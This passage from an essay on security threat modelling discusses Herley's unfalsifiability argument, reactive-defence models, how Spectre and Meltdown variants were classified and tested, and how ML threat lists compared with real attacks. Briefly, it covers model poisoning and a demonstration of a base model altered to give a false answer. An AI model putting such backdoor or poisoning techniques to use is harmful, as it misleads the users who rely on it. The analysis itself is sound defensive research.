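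Listing possible attacks by deducing them from a threat model makes this worse, because every attack listed is a reason to add a defence. If the list gives no date by which an attack should have appeared, a defender can never say that the money spent on defending against it was wasted.

The resulting rules can be impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account is sufficient protection against a thief who tries a password stolen from one website on another. But Herley cites a calculation that a person with 100 accounts and moderately strong passwords (40 random bits each) would have to remember 4,525 random bits, 4,000 for the passwords and the rest to match them to accounts. This is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Experts do not agree on which rules to drop. A survey of 231 of them found great variation in the importance they gave to different pieces of advice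 for users. Vulnerability scoring systems are one attempt to provide a ranking.

Organisations also have an incentive to keep adding defences. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) points out that executives who are personally liable prefer caution. They are easily persuaded that a new control helps, but nobody can prove to them that removing an old one does no harm.

### Two kinds of claim

Herley and van Oorschot traced much of the trouble to a confusion between deductive claims, which follow with certainty from their premises, and empirical claims, which generalise from observation and may be wrong. "A 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key" is true by definition if "more secure" means "longer", but then it gives us no information about the world. If it means that people with the longer key will suffer fewer losses, the claim is empirical, even though it sounds deductive, because losses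 depend on what attackers do, and a longer key does not stop someone who copies it from the owner's computer.

They apply the same distinction to the term "provable security", since it is an empirical question whether a real system matches the model in a proof. A proof is still useful because it narrows the doubt to a few assumptions, as Lowe's proof did for the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol.

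Their best example of a serious mistake is the rule that passwords must contain capitals, digits and special characters. Robert Morris Sr. and Ken Thompson recommended such passwords in the late 1970s, after finding that users chose English words. They assumed the rule would push people towards random-looking strings, but they also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made it difficult to check whether it did. Organisations enforced the rule for about three decades before researchers measured its effect and found that people had not responded as expected. Compulsory password changes also helped less than expected, because an attacker who knew someone's old password could often guess the new one.

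This history supports the complaint about waste. It is weaker evidence for the logical argument, because the prediction that users would choose random-looking strings could always have been refuted, though hardly anyone tried to do so.

### Letting attackers set the priorities

A defender who can't rank defences by argument could instead strengthen whatever attackers target. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proved that, under certain conditions, this works almost as well as the best fixed plan made in advance. Security experts tend to dismiss the strategy as merely reacting to the last attack.

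In their model, a company's system is a network of states, such as "the attacker controls the web server", with routes leading from one to another. The attacker starts outside, follows a path and collects a reward at each valuable state along it. The defender has a fixed budget B to divide among the routes. Spending d on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it by d/w, where w is the size of the route's *attack surface*. The group compares this to blocking a hallway with bricks: the wider the hallway, the more bricks it takes to build a wall of a given height. No route is ever completely closed, because an attacker who accepts the higher cost can still use it.

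In each round, the defender divides the budget, and the attacker, who can see the division, chooses a path. The defender then learns which path it was. Two kinds of defender play this game:

- The *proactive* defender knows the whole network and all the rewards from the start, but has to choose one division of the budget and keep it.
- The *reactive* defender knows nothing in advance and spends nothing on a route until an attacker has used it. After that, the route's weight in the budget grows exponentially with the number of attacks on it, faster for routes that are cheap to defend. The growth rate falls as attacks accumulate, so the defender does not overreact to the latest one.

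One network in the paper is a star, in which every target has its own route from the outside and only one target is valuable. Suppose the star has 20 servers, each with an attack surface of 1, and the budget is 100. An attacker attacks the valuable server ten times.

| Defender | Attacker's cost, first raid | Attacker's cost, each later raid | Total for ten raids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive, knows which server is valuable | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
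| Proactive, does not know, so spends 5 on each | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Reactive | 0 | 100 | 900 |

The reactive defender loses the first round completely because nobody has used the attack route before, but then does as well as the defender who knew everything. The proactive defender who had to guess does far worse than either.

Real attackers may switch between several valuable targets, so Barth and colleagues proved a bound for the worst case. After T rounds, the attacker's average profit per round against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against the best fixed defence by at most

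B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + m) / T

where E is the number of routes and m is the average of 1/w. With 20 routes and a budget of 100, as in the example, the excess is at most 16 after 100 rounds, 4 after 1,000 and 1.3 after 10,000. The number of routes makes surprisingly little difference. With 400 of them, the limit after 1,000 rounds would be about 6. This matters for anyone who doubts that threat models are complete, since the reactive defender needs no list of routes at all.

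The group proved a similar result for the attacker's *return on attack*, the reward divided by the cost, but that guarantee can take a very long time to apply. In the star network, the theorem guarantees a return within 10% of what the best fixed defence would allow only after about 12 million rounds. In the steady case in the table, 11 rounds are enough. The 12 million is the proof's worst case, and a real defender would probably need far fewer. The theorem shows that a reactive defender eventually catches up, but not that it does so soon.

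A reactive defender can also do better than a proactive one, because a proactive plan depends on correct assumptions about what attackers want. Barth and colleagues describe a software company that finds five equally severe flaws in its product. A proactive company would spend equally on all five, while a reactive one might concentrate on the flaw that attackers are exploiting.

The proactive defender in this comparison has the advantage of perfect information but the disadvantage of being unable to learn. The group says much the same result holds if that defender may change the plan a fixed number of times. The theorem does not compare reaction with combining prediction and learning throughout, which is what a sensible company would do.

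### The next weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) reached a similar conclusion from economics. (This is Rainer Böhme, not the Böhme who wrote about the Android cropping tool.) In their *iterated weakest link* model, a defender faces several threats and can block each one by buying a particular defence. The defender knows what each defence costs, but knows only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the exact costs and uses the cheapest unblocked attack, if it is profitable. If the defender then blocks that attack, the attacker moves to the next cheapest.

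When British banks replaced signatures with a chip and PIN for card payments, they correctly expected fraud in shops to fall. But they did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines that did not check the chip, and to purchases that did not require the physical card.

In the model's main numerical example, the defender has an asset worth $1 million that earns 5%, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest of the 25 threats is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, a defender who is sure of these figures should block the first 11 threats, because the twelfth would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the attack would gain. The results change when the defender is less sure of the figures.

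| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance to invest: defences bought | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending | Can invest again later: defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | None | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
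| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | None | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

When uncertainty is moderate, a defender who has only one chance to invest buys an extra defence as a precaution. A defender who can invest again later buys three fewer defences and suffers more attacks, but still gets a much better return because less of the money goes on defences that turn out to be unnecessary. When uncertainty is high, the defender with one chance does best to buy nothing. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy.

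The model still supports some defence in advance, because even the defender who can wait buys nine defences before any attack has happened. At moderate uncertainty, that number rises if defences require a large investment the defender can't recover. The model also counts only the defender's own losses. A company may find it cheap to wait while criminals use its poorly protected computers to send spam to others.

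*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds a pre-release stage to the same model. Careful engineering at that stage makes attacks more expensive and reduces the defender's uncertainty about where the weaknesses are. The table gives a rough idea of what reducing uncertainty might be worth. Going from high to moderate uncertainty would cut the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1% and raise the return, before the cost of the analysis, from 35.2% to 52.8%. So a threat model could be worth its cost without predicting any new class of attack, if it ranked the known ones better than the defender would have by guessing.

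### Losses that happen only once

Both models depend on losses the defender can survive. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack takes 2.5% of the asset's value, and the asset earns 5% in the same round. A company that bought no defences and was successfully attacked every round would still make money, which is why giving up on defence can be rational.

In the other model, the first attack on an unknown route meets no defence. This is tolerable if the attacker steals some credit card numbers and comes back for more, but not if the first attack destroys the company, because the defender then has no chance to use what they learned. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reaction is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round". Their formula also gives no useful guarantee for a single round. With 20 routes and a budget of 100, it limits the attacker's extra profit to 522,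 but no defence in that example could cost the attacker more than 100 per round, so the limit is uninformative until the eighth round.

They also assume that the defender can move the budget freely, as when a manager reassigns staff from firewall rules to database access. The security kernel that Karger and Schell wanted was different, because it meant rebuilding operating systems from the core outwards. If the defence in the star network took five further rounds to build, the attacker would raid the server six times at no cost, and the attacker's total cost for the ten raids would fall from 900 to 400. A defender who needs years to build a defence has to start before the attacks do or accept years of losses.

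Finally, the reactive defender has to notice the attack and work out how it happened. Nobody found the Multics trap door until about a year after Karger and Schell had hinted at it in print. An organisation can't learn from an attack it hasn't noticed, including poisoning that is gradual enough to look like normal traffic.

The case for reaction is therefore strongest for spam, card fraud and routine break-ins, where attacks are frequent, visible and individually small. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge Barth's result in a footnote, saying it holds "in certain abstract models". The result doesn't contradict their advice for a system whose first failure would be very damaging.

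### Claims with conditions and dates

Defenders therefore depend on prediction for rare and irreversible attacks, where Herley's objection is hardest to answer. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Schneier on Security, 2016), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called Herley's argument "both true and not true". He agreed that it is easier to demand that all airline passengers take off their shoes than to show that they needn't. But he argued that budgets force people to choose, and that they can compare what different measures achieve for the money, though this is often "more of an art than a science".

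Herley replied in the post's comments that people should make such comparisons much more often. The difficulty arises when a measure brings no visible improvement and somebody insists that it is still necessary against "a sufficiently motivated attacker". Another reader pointed out that defenders do relax in practice. Companies used to repair flaws almost overnight if a worm could use them to spread, but they moved these repairs to the regular schedule once such worms had become rare. Nobody had to prove that this was safe, so the list of defences can shrink if somebody accepts the risk.

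Shostack, in the same discussion, recommended narrower claims. Nothing could refute "no programming language is secure", but one can test whether programs that keep user input separate from database commands suffer less from SQL injection than programs that don't. Herley agreed, and added that passing the test does not show that the technique is necessary. How much harm it does to wrongly treat something as necessary depends on the effort it wastes. A company that wrongly believes it must verify a piece of software wastes that effort once, whereas a needless rule for two billion users wastes their time indefinitely.

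Other critics objected to the philosophy. Spring, Moore and Pym argued in *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017) that many complaints about unscientific security research presume logical empiricism, which later philosophers have largely modified or rejected. They would rather ask why the research produces unsatisfactory results. Böhme claims to have resolved the split between deductive and empirical claims that Herley and van Oorschot treat as insurmountable. Neither reply helps much in deciding which defences to fund. Herley declined to take a side on whether falsifiability separates science from non-science, and the practical complaint doesn't depend on the answer: if no evidence could show that a defence is useless, none could correct a defender who wrongly relies on it.

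The most useful answer, which Herley also offers, is to state the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference, and by when. Others give similar advice. Pavlovic's *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) compares security claims to cryptographic keys, which have a limited lifetime. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) adds that each claim holds for a particular system and attacker model, either of which may need revising. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recommends that threat models state what a system guarantees, against which threats and under what conditions, and what the models do not cover.

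In the case of the learning spam filter, the claim "Organisations must screen their training mail for poisoning" can't be refuted. A refutable version would be "Among organisations that retrain their filters every week on all incoming mail, those that do not screen it will lose more legitimate messages over the next two years than those that do." If both groups lose the same number, the claim is false and an organisation has a good reason to spend its screening money on something else, although poisoning could still start in the third year.

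Comparing a protected group with an unprotected one requires enough attacks to count. It works for spam and fraud, where reacting to attacks also works. Defenders can't run this comparison for an attack that would happen once and ruin its victim. They can still test parts of the prediction, such as whether the attack works in a simulation and whether a real attacker could get the access it needs. They can also check how often earlier predictions made by the same method came true.

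## 2018–2020: a classification tree for processor attacks, tested branch by branch

Attacks on processors provide an unusually good record of this kind. In 2018 researchers classified the attacks then known, tried the combinations nobody had reported, and published their failures along with their successes. We can therefore calculate a hit rate for their classification, which is harder to do for the older lists.

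### Transient execution

Spectre works because processors predict what a program will do next, such as which branch it will take, and run instructions based on the guess. A processor may also run the instructions that follow a forbidden one before it blocks the forbidden one. Once it detects the wrong guess or the forbidden instruction, it discards the results, and the program continues as if the extra instructions had never run. Researchers call this *transient execution*.

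But any data the discarded instructions fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor's core. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so an attacker who times memory accesses can work out what the discarded instructions fetched and, if that data depended on a secret, the secret itself.

Spectre and Meltdown, made public on 3 January 2018, both work this way. In a Spectre attack, the processor mispredicts while running the victim's program, and the program's own instructions leave traces of its secrets. In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's program reads the operating system's memory. The processor rejects the read, but too late to stop the next few instructions from using the data.

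### Warnings before 2018

Gruss (2020), a member of one of the teams that discovered these attacks, describes in *Transient-Execution Attacks and Defenses* how close several people came to discovering them. In 2006 Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee pointed out that two programs could pass hidden messages using speculative execution, in which the processor guesses ahead. Others timed the processor's guesses to attack encryption programs. Cache researchers saw the effects of speculative execution in their graphs, but they had no control over it and regarded it as noise.

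In 2013 Ralf Hund and colleagues had an ordinary program try to read the memory of the operating system's kernel. They learned about the kernel's layout from how long the system took to report the error. Three years later, Gruss's team found that kernel data sometimes ended up in the cache after a program asked the processor to fetch it in advance. Intel couldn't reproduce this and stopped pursuing it. The team had misidentified the cause, which was speculative execution inside the kernel.

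Gruss and another researcher, Anders Fogh, then discussed actually trying to read kernel memory. Gruss argued against it because programmers, including his own students, read kernel memory by accident all the time, and somebody would have noticed a leak. Fogh tried it anyway and published the attempt as a failure in July 2017, though his code later turned out to work unchanged on certain machines. By that July, Jann Horn of Google had found both Spectre and Meltdown and told the manufacturers. Other teams found one or both before the end of the year.

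So the ingredients had been public for years, but nobody seems to have realized that discarded instructions could leak the data itself. Earlier cache attacks had revealed only facts about the data, such as which address a program had used, and careful programmers already knew how to hide those.

### Building the tree

Many variants of Spectre and Meltdown appeared during 2018, under confusing names. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, arranged them in a tree by what causes the transient execution. Spectre attacks follow a wrong prediction, and Meltdown attacks follow a *fault*, an error that the processor reports and a program can recover from. "Spectre Variant 1.2" had been misnamed, since it involved no prediction, so the group moved it to the Meltdown side.

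They divided the Spectre side by the predictor that an attacker exploits. Processors have separate mechanisms for guessing:

- whether a program will take a fork,
- where a jump will lead,
- where a function will return to,
- whether a read depends on an earlier write.

All but the last of these predictors learn from past behaviour, so an attacker has to train them to guess wrong. The attacker can do this from the victim's program or from another one, using either the instruction to be mispredicted or a different one that shares its slot in the predictor's memory. That makes four training methods for each of three predictors, or 36 combinations across processors from Intel, AMD and ARM. Earlier work had shown that 14 were possible, and the group tested the other 22.

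On the Meltdown side, the group went through the types of error a processor can report, such as division by zero, and subdivided memory-access errors by the permission violated. The processor's manual lists both the error types and the permissions, so the group did not have to invent the categories.

The search found six previously overlooked attacks. Four were new ways to train a predictor for Spectre, three for the fork predictor and one for the jump predictor. (An early version of the paper listed seven attacks, with five new training methods.) The new training methods mattered because some defences assumed that attackers would train the predictor in particular ways. Intel's SGX, for example, creates protected areas of memory called enclaves, and some systems let an enclave run only once. That ruled out the known attacks on the fork predictor, which had to run the enclave repeatedly to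 train the predictor. With one of the new methods, an attacker could do the training outside the enclave.

The other two attacks were of the Meltdown type. The first bypassed memory protection keys, a feature of Intel's server processors that other researchers had just proposed as a defence against Spectre. The group demonstrated this on a server rented from Amazon. The second bypassed an old instruction that checks whether a program is reading past the end of an array. It also worked on AMD processors, which many people had thought immune to Meltdown.

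### Counting hits and misses

The hit rate depends on what we count.

| Newly tested | Worked | Did not work | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre combinations, Intel | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Spectre combinations, AMD | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Spectre combinations, ARM | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Spectre combinations, all three makers | 16 | 6 | 73% |
| Meltdown entries in the tree | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| All entries in the tree, any maker | 6 | 6 | 50% |

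The last row counts an attack once if it worked on at least one maker's processors, so the 16 successful Spectre combinations contribute only four new entries.

The 22 Spectre combinations also allow a comparison of deduction with the usual alternative, analogy, which forecasts that old attacks will carry over to new systems. Ten of the combinations involved an attack already shown on another maker's processor, and only four of these worked. The other 12 involved attacks that nobody had shown on any processor, and all 12 worked. Deduction clearly predicted better than analogy here, although the 12 are four attacks, each tried on three makers' processors, which have much in common.

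The group published its predictions and results together, which is a reason for caution because nobody outside it could see the predictions before the tests. The negative results partly make up for this, since a group that wanted only to look prescient would have left them out. The experiments also used vulnerable code that the researchers had written for the purpose, so most of the hits are *feasible* rather than *demonstrated* on the scale used here.

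### Failures that later became attacks

Loeb, in *New Spectre & Meltdown Attacks Show Limits of CPU Vulnerabilities*, took comfort from the six failures on the Meltdown side, describing them as attacks "we probably don't have to worry about". Canella and colleagues had been more careful and warned that their experiments might simply have failed. At least three of the six have since turned out to leak:

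- **Forbidden access to user memory.** Processors can stop the kernel from reading ordinary programs' memory by mistake. The group found no leak when an access broke this rule. *Fallout* (2019) reports that such violations can trigger a leak from the store buffer, which holds data on its way to memory.
- **Segment limits.** An older form of memory protection divides memory into segments. The group found that reads beyond the end of a segment leaked nothing. By 2020, Yuan Xiao and colleagues had found a leak on AMD processors.
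- **Division by zero.** In the group's tests, the processor carried on with a harmless zero as the result. In August 2023 AMD disclosed that its first Zen processors, the generation of the group's main AMD test machines, could carry on with the result of an earlier division instead.

Counting these three, 9 of the 12 new entries in the tree (75%) have worked, and the figure for the Meltdown side rises from 25% to 63%. The leaked data is not always what the group had looked for. In the first case, for example, it comes from other recent writes. But the tree defines these entries by the type of error, so they count as hits without widening the class. Gruss's June 2020 version of the tree also has entries under alignment errors, another of the six.

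Something similar happened with the Spectre attacks. The group had failed to train AMD's jump predictor with a different instruction, and suspected this was because they had not worked out how the processor assigns slots. In 2022 Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi worked out how several AMD processors assign them, and used this in an attack called Retbleed.

These reversals illustrate Herley's point that we can observe insecurity but not security, and they mean the 75% could still rise.

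### What the tree missed

The group found no leaks after errors other than faults, and hypothesized that Meltdown is possible only with faults. This turned out to be wrong within months, when ZombieLoad became public in May 2019. ZombieLoad also exploits *assists*, small routines that a processor runs internally to deal with unusual situations, so it can work without a fault. The tree had no place for such attacks, and later versions added branches for them.

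ZombieLoad and a related attack called RIDL also leaked data from small internal buffers rather than from the cache. Canella and colleagues had recommended testing whether more Meltdown attacks could use such buffers. Four of the nine researchers also worked on ZombieLoad, so this apparently good forecast is weak evidence that the tree led anyone to the attacks.

Still, the tree did better than informal expectations. In slides for an August 2019 talk, Canella and colleagues recalled that once software patches for Meltdown were out, everyone thought there was nothing left to attack. *The Evolution of Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss, 2020) reports that researchers at first expected more variants of Spectre but took Meltdown for a one-off. By 2020, Gruss counted far more Meltdown variants than Spectre variants.

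### Load Value Injection

A Meltdown attack lets the attacker's program read data it should not get. In 2020 Van Bulck, Moghimi and colleagues reversed this in *LVI* with Load Value Injection, which feeds wrong data to the victim's program. Intel's *Load Value Injection* describes an attacker who causes one of the victim's reads to fail and may be able to choose the value the processor supplies instead. The victim's next instructions briefly use this false value and can leave traces of the victim's secrets in the cache.

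Gruss recalls that Jo Van Bulck suggested the idea while they were working on ZombieLoad and Fallout. It had a precedent, because Spectre had turned an older kind of attack around in the same way. Attackers had first observed a processor's guesses and then learned to influence them. Arranged in a grid, the four kinds of attack look like this:

| | Attacker takes information from the victim | Attacker plants something in the victim |
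|---|---|---|
| The processor's guesses | Attacks on branch prediction, from 2007 | Spectre, 2018 |
| Data | Meltdown, 2018 | Load Value Injection, 2020 |

The grid appeared together with the attack, so we can't count it as a published prediction, although anyone who had drawn it in 2018 would have seen an empty cell. This case is better evidence that thinking in categories helps researchers find attacks than that anyone predicted this one from a particular list.

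Load Value Injection also undermined some advice in the 2018 paper. Canella and colleagues had written that a processor could block Meltdown by supplying a dummy value instead of the forbidden data. Some processors supplied zero. This stops the attacker from reading the data, but a victim that receives an unexpected zero is working with a false value, and Van Bulck's group exploited this against SGX enclaves.

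*Load Value Injection (CVE-2020-0551)* (2020) calls the attack impractical in real-world settings where the operating system is trustworthy. But SGX's threat model assumes that the operating system may be malicious, which would give the attacker much more control over when reads fail.

Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss conclude that the discovery of new variants "increasingly builds on this systematic view". All three had a stake in the field and two had helped create the classification tree, so their conclusion isn't independent. A later survey of defences, *SoK* (2021), supports part of it. The survey adopts the group's names for the attacks and credits the classification with revealing several new variants.

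### Enumeration by computer

Other researchers used computers to enumerate attacks, much as Lowe had done for protocols. In 2018 Caroline Trippel, Daniel Lustig and Margaret Martonosi presented CheckMate. The user gives it a description of how a processor orders its internal events and a pattern of events typical of some kind of attack. CheckMate then searches for short programs that would produce the pattern. It produced programs equivalent to Spectre and Meltdown when given the cache technique used in the original attacks, and two variants that nobody had published, SpectrePrime and MeltdownPrime, when given a different one. The researchers ran SpectrePrime on an Intel processor, where it recovered the secret with 99.95% accuracy.

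CheckMate found the original attacks after they were already public, so this part of the result is a test of the program rather than a forecast. Whether SpectrePrime is a new class of attack depends on the classification. It isn't one in Canella's tree, which by design does not sort attacks by how the attacker recovers the traces.

Shuwen Deng, Wenjie Xiong and Jakub Szefer enumerated attacks that exploit the timing of the cache. They described each attack as three steps. The first operation sets the state of part of the cache, the second changes it, and an attacker learns what happened from the time the third takes. They went through all the combinations of steps and removed those that would give an attacker no information. An early version in 2018 yielded 28 types of attack, including 20 that had already been described. By 2020 an extended model had 88 types, and the group had generated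 1,094 small programs to test for them. Intel and AMD processors were vulnerable to different types.

An exhaustive list like this covers only what the model can express, as Lowe's proof did. Testing real processors partly avoids this problem. Xiao's group found the AMD segment leak with a framework for running such tests systematically. Daniel Moghimi and colleagues wrote a program that tried many variations of Meltdown attacks and found a leak from another internal buffer.

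### Why prediction worked here

Prediction was easier for Canella and colleagues than it had been for the Berkeley group in 2006. They started from attacks that already worked, so they knew the mechanism and could vary one part at a time. The parts were finite in number, and the manufacturers had documented many of them. A researcher with a handful of ordinary computers could often determine whether a combination worked on a given processor, without waiting for a real attack. The success of an attack on a spam filter, by contrast, depends on the mail, the users and how often somebody retrains the filter.

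The misses fit this explanation. Processor manuals cover error types and memory permissions because programmers need them. Manufacturers publish much less about internal buffers and about what a processor does when it has to repeat a read, and the surprises of 2019 came from these areas. Even in 2020, Gruss could only suspect the exact cause of ZombieLoad. Finding the first attacks was harder still. No classification of transient-execution attacks existed before Spectre and Meltdown, and the people who came closest to discovering them dismissed the idea or misread their results.

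### Real attackers

Almost nine years after Spectre and Meltdown became public, there seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal or spy using them or their variants against a victim. The closest is a working Spectre exploit that Julien Voisin described in March 2021, after somebody uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. It could read the file of hashed passwords on a vulnerable Linux machine, but it probably came from a commercial toolkit for penetration testers. The precision of the tree's new entries is therefore 75% if publication counts as success and, as far as anyone knows, zero if only use by attackers counts.

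Such attacks may leave nothing in a computer's ordinary logs, so some may have gone unnoticed. But attackers also have good reasons to prefer other methods. To use a processor attack, they must first get their code running on the victim's machine or find suitable code already there. Canella and colleagues searched version 5.0 of the Linux kernel and found 172 places where a Spectre attack could make the processor load data into the cache but not leak it. They found no instances of the pattern from the original Spectre paper, which does leak the data, because the kernel's developers had removed them. And a successful attack can only read data, whereas phishing or an ordinary software bug often gives control of the machine with less effort.

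Defenders nevertheless accepted slower machines in return for protection. In tests that Canella and colleagues cite, the default defences in Linux slowed Intel machines by 7–16% and AMD machines by 3–4%. Nobody can tell how much of this protection was necessary, since it may be why attackers never bothered. Cloud companies have the strongest case for the defences, because they run strangers' programs side by side on the same processor. Canella and colleagues thought most other users faced little risk and the default defences were probably enough for them.

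## 2018–2022: lists of threats to deep learning compared with what attackers did

By 2018, the main open question about attacks on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was whether criminals would take an interest in such attacks. No laboratory can test that, whereas the processor researchers could test their predictions on a few machines of their own. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, counted more than 200 papers in two years on ways to attack machine learning. Engineers, lawyers and officials couldn't keep up, and between 2018 and 2020 three groups drew up lists of threats to help them.

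Most of the attacks on AI in these lists had already worked in experiments, so the lists were at most forecasts of what attackers would do, rather than of what researchers would discover.

### How the groups made their lists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) built on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017 for experts on AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors reasoned from general properties of AI. A trained system is cheap to copy, may do a task better than any person, keeps its user at a distance from the victim and has weaknesses of its own. They inferred that familiar attacks would become cheaper and more common and that new ones would appear. They illustrated this with 19 scenarios, of which only two are attacks on AI systems and the other 17 are uses of AI to attack something else. They warned that the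 scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", but they considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, which in effect sets a deadline of February 2023.

Siva Kumar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, sorted the research papers into 11 kinds of deliberate attack and six ways a system can fail without an attacker. They revised the list after trying it out with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. Marshall and colleagues organised Microsoft's review questions for engineers around this list and added a severity rating for each threat. They called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because nobody had standard ways to detect it and many companies trained on public data they had not checked.

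The third list, from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, is the closest in method to STRIDE. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and examines what could go wrong with each. It lists 78 risks and ranks the top ten.

Shostack reviewed both of the later lists in early 2020. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) points out that three of Microsoft's eight questions about harm to customers concern trolling or bad publicity. Shostack saw in them the influence of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that users taught to post racist messages. Those questions therefore probably came from an incident rather than from deduction. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the same blog, Shostack found the Berryville risks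 vague and very mixed, since some are things an attacker could do, some are things that could go wrong, and others are the consequences. A company worried about leaks would not know whether to look under "data confidentiality" or "storage".

### Every fourth entry

Taking every fourth entry from each list, in printed order, is one way to avoid picking only the successes. This gives eight entries from the 19 scenarios, Microsoft's 11 attacks and the Berryville top ten.

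| Entry | List | Evidence when listed | Known use by attackers up to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds of human-like bots overload a service | Brundage | Hypothesised | None established | No hit |
| Copying a model by querying it | Brundage | Demonstrated (2016) | Reported 2025–2026 | Partial hit, late |
| Swarms of cooperating drones | Brundage | Feasible | Reported 2021, clearer by 2025 | Hit, probably late |
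| Personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts | Brundage | Hypothesised | Disputed reports (2025) | No hit |
| Membership inference | Microsoft | Demonstrated (2016) | None established | No hit |
| AI provider recovers a customer's training data | Microsoft | Feasible (2017) | None established | No hit |
| Compromised base model corrupts models built on it | Berryville | Feasible (2017) | None established | No hit |
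| Overfitting (a model memorises its training data) | Berryville | Not an attack | Not applicable | Cannot be scored |

Precision for use by attackers is therefore one in seven, or 14%, and 21% if the partial hit counts as half. Several of these scores are open to dispute:

- **Bots.** In 2025 AI companies' crawlers overloaded a number of websites, and some of them posed as ordinary browsers. They were collecting data and did not mean to shut anything down.
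- **Model copying.** The reported cases were distillation, which reproduces a model's behaviour, whereas Brundage's scenario is about inferring its parameters.
- **Swarms.** The Israeli army reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, but it is unclear how much the drones decided for themselves. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that let several drones coordinate a strike.
- **Disinformation.** Documents that became public in 2025 suggest that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, had built a system for personalised propaganda. The company denied it.
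- **Base models.** In 2023 a French start-up, Mithril Security, uploaded a language model that it had altered to give one false answer, under a name resembling the original developer's. That was a demonstration. Criminals have also uploaded models, but the ones found so far hid ordinary malicious code that ran when somebody loaded the file.

With a sample this small, a different starting point could change the result. Brundage's first scenario, automated social engineering (using AI to trick people), has clearly come true. When the group wrote, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. In 2019 criminals imitated an executive's voice to take about $243,000 from a British energy company. In the same scenario, chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat.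 In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake.

Microsoft's guidance also correctly warned about compromised software that AI systems depend on, although this case is outside the sample. In December 2022, somebody published a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building neural networks, and people who installed a test version of PyTorch got the malicious package too.

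Impersonating the boss and tampering with software were established crimes before anyone used AI to commit them or targeted AI systems with them, so someone who simply assumed that old attacks would carry over would have predicted them too. The entries that depend on a peculiarity of machine learning did much worse as predictions.

### An attacker bound by strange rules

One of those peculiarities, the adversarial example (an input altered for evasion), dominated the research. The usual experiment gives the attacker a picture x with the correct label y, and the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the model's error L:

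maximise L(x + δ, y), with the size of δ below ε

where ε is a fixed limit, often so low that a person would hardly notice the change. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the error.

Well over fifty papers on defences had adopted rules that limited the attacker to changes nobody could tell from the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey this limit, and found none. Someone who streams a boxing match without paying for the rights needs to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped. A spammer who hides text in an image can draw the whole image from scratch. Someone who writes malware can rearrange the code in any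 way that leaves it working.

They also criticised the usual mathematical measure of how much a picture has changed. A person sees no difference when a picture moves one pixel to the left, but the change is large by this measure because nearly every pixel has a new value.

The most popular example in these papers was a stop sign that an attacker had subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. In reply, Gilmer and colleagues showed a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. A car that can't cope with a missing sign is unsafe even if nobody attacks it.

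This criticism applies to the lists too. Siva Kumar and colleagues described an attacker who "stealthily modifies the query" and gave noise on an X-ray as their first example. McGraw and colleagues ranked adversarial examples first among their ten risks, though they said the attack might be getting more attention than it deserved. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to name at least one plausible situation for each set of rules, and admitted that their own situations were only sketches. They did not argue against preparing for hypothetical attacks.

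### What phishers did instead

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from plausibility, but Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence. The idea for the paper came from a research seminar in July 2022 where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

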